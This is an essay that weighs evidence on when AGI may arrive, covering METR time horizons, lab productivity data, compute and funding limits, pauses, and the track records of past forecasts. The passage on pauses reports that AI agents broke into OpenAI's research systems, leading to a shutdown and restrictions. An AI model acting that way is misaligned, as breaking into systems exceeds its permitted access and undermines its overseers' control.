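The trend on METR's own tasks is thus fairly secure, but it is much more doubtful that those tasks represent real work. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can check the result. METR compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers who know nothing about the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in eight hours. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. People who share the graph seldom mention these limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople posting it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion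 of knowledge workers.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. When he uses the best models available on 1 September, the gaps grow to 133 and 177 times, implying a horizon of only 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. He derived the test estimates in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, rather than from a METR measurement, so the same-model figures of 33 and 41 are probably safer.

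A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at the November rate. If real work trailed the tests by a constant 18 months, a forecast of 2028 would become 2030, which is still far from 2050. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If he is right, extending METR's line is a poor way to predict when AI will do people's jobs.

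OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging at a lower success rate. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The odds of success therefore rose from 0.30 to 0.85. With β equal to 1 in METR's curve, the horizon grows in proportion to the odds, so it grew by a factor of 2.85 in seven months. It doubled every 4.6 months, only a little slower than METR's trend.

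Naam's slow growth and this faster growth can both be real, because requests that no agent could fulfil make an 80% success rate harder to reach. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80%. Researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve, which hides some of the progress. A lab could settle the matter most simply by giving each new model the same few hundred real requests, having people judge the results, and publishing the success rates for two years.

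### The abilities that tests may miss

Sceptics have a plausible explanation for why models would improve faster on tests than on other work. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success. A program can check a proof or run code, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

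METR included some tasks of the second kind in its November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Judgment has no equivalent of the doubling time, so forecasters have to guess whether models are one year or fifteen years away.

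Other abilities that current systems may lack include learning from experience after training, on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and the physical skills that some definitions of AGI require.

The largest survey result on the skeptical side comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its survey of 475 researchers, published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. For a long time, this was the best single reason to doubt the AI labs' predicted dates.

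It has aged badly in some respects. When the AAAI published it, a leading model had a time horizon of about an hour, and by November 2026 the figure was around 40 times longer. That month, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had given solving one of these problems one of the latest dates of any task. Also that month, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out.

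But a sceptic can point out that mathematics is the clearest example of checkable work. A model can generate thousands of ideas for a proof and keep the one that holds, but it can't do the same for a decision about whom to hire. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can do more than recombine what people have written, but much weaker evidence that it can exercise judgment on questions where nobody can quickly tell who was right.

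The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. A respondent in early 2025 might have pictured larger language models trained on more text. The agents of 2026 owe much to reinforcement learning, and labs run them in large teams. One could fairly call that a new approach or more of the same. The AAAI also asked about a method rather than a year, so if AGI arrived in 2029 with the help of one new idea, the 76% would still have been right. The survey therefore gives little support to any particular date, and no one seems to have repeated it since the agents improved.

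Results in 2027 could shift this argument considerably. If METR's researchers begin to use tests that models have designed, and success rates inside the labs rise as fast on vague requests as on clear ones, there will be little evidence left that models lack a necessary ability. If the time horizon reaches several months of work but those two measures barely move, extending the trend to AGI will be hard to defend.

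### How AI could speed up its own development

Forecasts that extend today's trend may still date AGI too late, because progress could speed up. When a lab trains a model that can write code and run experiments, its researchers can use it to test more ideas. Some of those ideas make the next model better for the same amount of computing power, and that model helps the researchers test still more. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, although for now people remain part of the loop.

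The feedback loop keeps accelerating only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. The easiest ideas run out, so each round needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before. The second round then takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7, and no number of rounds takes more than five years in total. In theory this is an intelligence explosion, though physical limits would stop it at some point. If each round needs 1.65 times as much research instead, the rounds take 12 months, 13.2, 14.5 and so on, so progress gradually slows even though AI still helps a great deal.

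Nobody has measured the second of these numbers well. Those who expect an explosion argue that software can improve without waiting for factories, and that a lab can run thousands of copies of a good AI researcher at once. Skeptics argue that research consists of many steps, and the slowest ones limit the overall speed. If half of a project's time goes on coding and half on waiting for experiments, an AI that codes ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes the same point about the company's own work, saying that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

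Computing power is one of those bottlenecks. More coders do not help if every experiment has to wait for chips, and some questions can be answered only by a large training run that takes months. One reply is that better judgment makes each experiment count for more. A researcher whose experiments succeed one time in five, instead of one in ten, makes twice as much progress with the same chips. How much chips limit progress therefore depends on the disputed question of whether AI will remain poor at choosing what to try or become better at it than people.

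### What three companies have measured

The highest measured speed-up is the one METR found at Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gives only 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

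The range matters because METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. At a value near 2.9, AI would be changing the pace of the field, while at 1.1 there would be little acceleration to attribute to it. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so the doubts about time horizons apply here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing return has appeared so far. That supports the case for further acceleration, but bottlenecks of the kind OpenAI describes tend to appear only after the easier parts have been automated. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and considered it a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

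OpenAI has published the most detail about daily work. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every day worked by a human, and its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. By the November report, the median had risen to $2,400 a day. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, so AI may explain only part of the increase. These figures measure effort, and OpenAI says research as a whole probably won't speed up as much.

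The success rates are more relevant. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports an overall rate of 46%, but the rate varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs and failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. If failures were independent and nobody retried anything, a project of five tasks with a 46% success rate each would succeed without help about 2% of the time, which is why people still supervise the agents. Between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI could still say in September that it had an automated research intern,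 because it defines an intern as a system that works under human direction.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of capabilities had continued to rise at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

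These two statements are hard to reconcile fully. Kavukcuoglu may have been counting any help that AI gives to the people who build its successors. That help could be consistent with a steady index if researchers would otherwise have fallen behind. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements and because admitting to no speed-up doesn't impress customers or investors.

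The three companies may be at different stages. Anthropic's models were the strongest at coding for much of 2026, so the effect might appear there first. The companies also measure different things, and most of METR's key evidence from Anthropic remains confidential. Naam argues that Anthropic should publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. If all three labs reported the same index every quarter, along with the computing power they used, a year of results would show whether the acceleration is spreading and growing. If the speed-up rose from 2 to 3 while the supply of chips grew at its usual rate, that would suggest a real feedback loop, but if it stayed at 2, AI would look more like a useful new tool.

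Even a one-off gain would move some dates a long way. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2050, 24 years from now, and assumes progress at its old speed. If the whole field permanently worked twice as fast, the same progress would take 12 years, moving the date to 2038. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the date would be about 2044. Some members of the expert panel that gave 2050 had probably already allowed for faster research, so their dates should move less.

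### Chips, electricity and money

Progress has depended on a rapid increase in computing power, which could stop before AGI arrives. How much this would delay AGI depends on how much of the progress comes from better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If the computing power used in the largest training runs also grows fourfold a year, the combined growth is 24-fold a year. If training runs then stopped growing, only the sixfold gain would remain. Progress that would have taken four years would take about seven, and a forecast of 2030 would become 2033 or 2034.

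That example assumes researchers will keep finding better algorithms at the same rate, which they might not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing power than outsiders usually assume. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress both by making training runs smaller and by reducing the number of new ideas.

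A lack of electricity can delay the use of new chips, because a company can usually buy chips faster than a utility can build a power station or connect a new site to the grid. China, by contrast, has abundant energy but makes too few advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Since the first AGI will probably come from whichever company is ahead, a limit that affects only one country delays AGI much less than one that affects every country.

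Funding is harder to predict. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It spends roughly two dollars for every dollar it earns, so it depends on investors who expect much larger revenues. Investors are still confident for now, and Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's recent "blockbuster IPO". If they lost confidence, the labs would cancel data centres and the growth in computing power would slow within a year or two. A person could therefore be right that current methods can produce AGI but expect it ten years too early. Existing data centres would keep running, however, so a crash would slow research without ending it.

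### Pauses and laws

Governments and the labs could also delay AGI on purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Several companies have since paused some of their work, and the results show that it is hard to turn a pause into a real delay.

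On 20 July, after discovering that agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it added further restrictions for Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI reports that in the following week the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models, whose share rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. It concludes that computing power will naturally shift to other uses when new controls are introduced. A rule that restricts one model may therefore change what a lab works on without slowing its research much.

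Later pauses were also short. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. At the end of November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, while smaller research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, probably because much of the progress comes from research done in the meantime, which gives the delayed model better methods to start from. Such pauses have far too little effect to explain any disagreement about AGI dates, though they may matter more as practice for longer ones.

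Laws could do more, but they are slow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which has become law. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, they would begin around the start of 2029. That would be too late to affect AGI if it arrives in 2028, but early enough if it arrives in 2033, the safety leaders' estimate. An American limit would also leave Chinese labs free to continue, although chip restrictions already slow them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects to take twice as long between major releases if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

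A forecast should account for the chance of a long pause unless it explicitly excludes one. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if development continues at full speed, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent that. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so the forecaster does not expect AGI by 2030 despite thinking that the methods will probably work in time. The true figure may be lower, because governments are most likely to step in if AI is advancing quickly and frightening people, the same circumstances in which AGI would otherwise have arrived by 2030.

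## Whose forecasts have held up so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by 2030. The safety leaders gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by then, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave it 1%. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the safety leaders will have given the true outcome 25 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the true outcome only 1.3 times as much probability as the safety leaders did (99% against 75%). The absence of AGI by then would therefore be weak evidence of which group understood the technology better, even if both had used the same definition.

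For now, only short-range forecasts can be scored, such as how well AI will do on a particular test by the end of next year. Using them to decide whose AGI date to trust assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people who predict well one year ahead also predict well ten years ahead, and that test results have a lot to do with AGI.

### The 2025 forecasting contest

People who expect AGI early have one good public forecasting record, from a contest that the website AI Digest ran to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people entered, mostly after seeing AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. Almost three-quarters had some experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the entrants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad,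 such as human extinction. Their views are therefore close to those of the AI safety community, though few of them are leaders in it.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
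| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five tests were good overall, though clearly too low for Cybench and moderately too high for SWE-bench. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced o3 while the contest was open, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and about two-thirds of entrants made their predictions after that.

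The entrants did much worse on revenue and public opinion. Some of the revenue error came from the contest itself, which gave a starting figure that was months out of date. But many entrants also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have given only about $19.2 billion. On public opinion, the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem was less than a third of what the entrants predicted.

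Entrants who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly higher than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, according to the AI Futures Project, and two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th. Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

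### Experts and superforecasters expected less

Groups with later AGI dates have usually underestimated AI's test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. These included questions about AI's results on four tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

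| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions. Language models improved faster than expected, which explains all four results, so the experts' real advantage is probably closer to the two- to fourfold ratio on a single question. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the questions were independent.

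It is also unclear whether the experts did better because they knew more about AI. In the same tournament, experts on climate technology were more optimistic than the superforecasters but less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Experts may simply be optimistic about their own field, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend.

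The institute's newer panel of experts has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still years too late, but the jump was smaller than the percentages make it look.

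In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, about double the record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median was already too low, and a further improvement of just over a tenth by the end of the year would put the record above the other two medians.

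The record has very probably passed them since. By November GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, meaning it could complete tasks of that length half the time. In the simplest version of METR's curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratio was closer to an eighth in early 2026, when the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. These ratios would put Astra's 80% horizon between five and ten hours. Todd, who is also on the panel, had predicted six hours.

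Todd made the same kind of mistake with FrontierMath. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He gives two reasons for his early errors. After progress sped up in 2024, he guessed that the future pace would fall halfway between the old one and the new one. He also thought of test scores as rising by a fixed number of points, which underestimates how quickly a low score becomes a high one, because a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

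Published AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate. In December 2024 more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

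Forecasters who notice that they have been too cautious can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra expected the 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low and raised her estimate to over 100 hours. At the recent pace, Astra's 40-hour horizon in November would grow to about 50 hours by the end of December, so her first forecast was too low and her second will probably be too high.

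### Dates that company leaders missed

Company leaders have mostly erred in the other direction. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 famous predictions and had settled five by September, only one of which came true. People who run AI companies made three of the four wrong predictions. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei predicted AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Altman predicted agents would join the workforce that year.

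Musk's is the most serious of these misses, because it was close to a prediction of AGI. In January 2026 he repeated nearly the same forecast for the end of 2026 or 2027. Amodei seems to have been right about the direction but too early, since AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026. Altman had said only that agents *might* join the workforce, and whether they did depends on what counts as joining. Anthropic's coding agent was already bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025.

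The fourth miss shows how much depends on the grading. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Ledger marked this wrong because the number of radiologists in the US grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Those figures show that his advice was bad, but the Ledger graded whether AI had replaced radiologists, when his prediction was about what AI could do.

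The one prediction that came true was made by a safety researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance. Yudkowsky made the bet against Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, so it hardly counts as a win for the whole field. One in five is also not a fair estimate of how often AI predictions come true, because the Ledger is a selection of the most prominent ones.

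Todd's rule of thumb, that events the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, gives a rough way to correct their AGI dates. If delays grow in proportion to the forecast, the actual wait would be one to three times as long as a leader predicted. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be better than almost everyone at almost everything in two to three years. Tripling that gives 2031 to 2034, a range that includes the safety leaders' median. If delays instead stay at a year or less even for longer forecasts, his prediction would come true by 2029 at the latest. Eighteen months of data is too little to tell which pattern holds.

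### The pace of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it gave month-by-month figures for many measures. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared these with actual results at the end of 2025 and concluded that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. AI's score on SWE-bench and OpenAI's valuation were lower than predicted, but OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

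The group averaged the predictions by category to get 65%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is a reasonable choice, and it made the group's own scenario look worse.

The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI take over coding after about 21 months and become superintelligent after about 33, by the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the two milestones would take about 32 and 51 months, which moves coding automation to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it estimated mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

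By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Lifland and colleagues had also dropped some older predictions and changed how they graded AI's effect on software research, so the rise doesn't come only from faster progress. They said their biggest error was on public attention, which was also one of the biggest in the contest. They had expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, and saw no sign that it had. In November, they used METR's estimate for Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

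The group assesses its own predictions, and Todd relies on its figure when he describes *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts. But the result is more favourable to Kokotajlo and Lifland than "behind schedule" suggests. Their own 50% dates for AGI were later than the scenario's, so they expected progress to be slower than it described, and for most of the period it was.

Kokotajlo also wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. Among other errors, he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. This praise comes from the blog of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and was introducing it to his readers.

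The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, another scenario of AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still undecided in June 2026.

### AGI surveys since 1972

Some old AGI forecasts can now be checked because their dates have passed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey report, describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. When asked how long it would take to build a machine as intelligent as an adult, 17% chose 20 years and 19% chose 50. The 20-year forecasts were wrong by any definition. The 50-year forecasts expired in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and were wrong by most definitions. The quarter who chose more than 50 years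 could still be right.

Researchers were less hopeful in 2006. At a conference that year for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Only 7% expected it by 2031.

People who choose to work on AGI have long given earlier dates. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* describes a poll of 60 people from a 2011 AGI conference, almost half of whom expected AGI before 2030. There are three years left for those forecasts to come true, but each respondent used their own definition of AGI, so some could already claim to have been right. Müller and Bostrom surveyed people from the same conference series about a year later and found a median date of 2040.

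That was also the overall median in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which combined 170 answers from four groups, including 72 from the AGI conferences. The median was 2050 among both the most cited AI researchers and a group of Greek AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom counted AI as having arrived when it could do most professions at least as well as a typical person, a much easier target than the later surveys used.

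Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. If so, the predicted date should move one year later each year. The table includes the main surveys in which respondents estimated when the chance of AGI would reach 50%.

| Asked in | Group | What has to arrive | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
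| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | Most professions | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | Published AI researchers | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | Published AI researchers | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Published AI researchers | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | Every non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century | 24 |

The three surveys of published researchers are the best test of whether the predicted date recedes as time passes, because they asked the same question. If researchers had kept AGI 45 years away, the date would have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023. Instead it barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. The earlier jump from 2040 to 2061 probably happened because the 2016 survey set a harder target and polled different people. The 2026 panel fits this pattern less well, because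 its experts also put AGI about 25 years away, three years after the published researchers did. But the panel answered a different question too, and repeating the 2023 survey would show whether the date has started to recede.

### Do test scores say anything about AGI?

How well someone predicts test scores may be a poor guide to how well they predict AGI. Two people can expect the same scores next year and disagree by decades about AGI, because only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards it. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median forecast was about 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

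The contest supports this view. Entrants with later HLMI dates predicted the test scores as well as the others did. The AI Futures Project remarked that, since the entrants were about right on test scores, AI would "naively" seem to be on track for their HLMI date of 2030, but the same reasoning would put AI on track for the later dates too. Similarly, participants in the 2022 tournament who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than the others.

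AI now beats the human experts' score on RE-Bench, but like METR's tasks, the benchmark is tidier than real work, because it consists of seven separate problems with quick feedback. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

Revenue is the best evidence against his view, because customers pay for usefulness and not for test scores. The contest's entrants predicted only about half of the revenue for 2025, though most of them expected HLMI within 15 years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected annual revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65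 billion.

Revenue is still an imperfect measure of progress towards AGI. Lifland and colleagues point out that it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. And $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's economic output, while a machine that could do most jobs would be worth a large part of it. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not have had large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

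People with late AGI dates should therefore respond to this record differently depending on their reasons. A superforecaster who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 partly because AI seemed unlikely to win a mathematics medal by 2025 has lost that reason and should move to an earlier date. High test scores do little to weaken Erdil's kind of scepticism, because it doesn't depend on slow progress in tests. Fast-growing revenue weakens that scepticism somewhat, and AI that took over whole jobs would weaken it far more.
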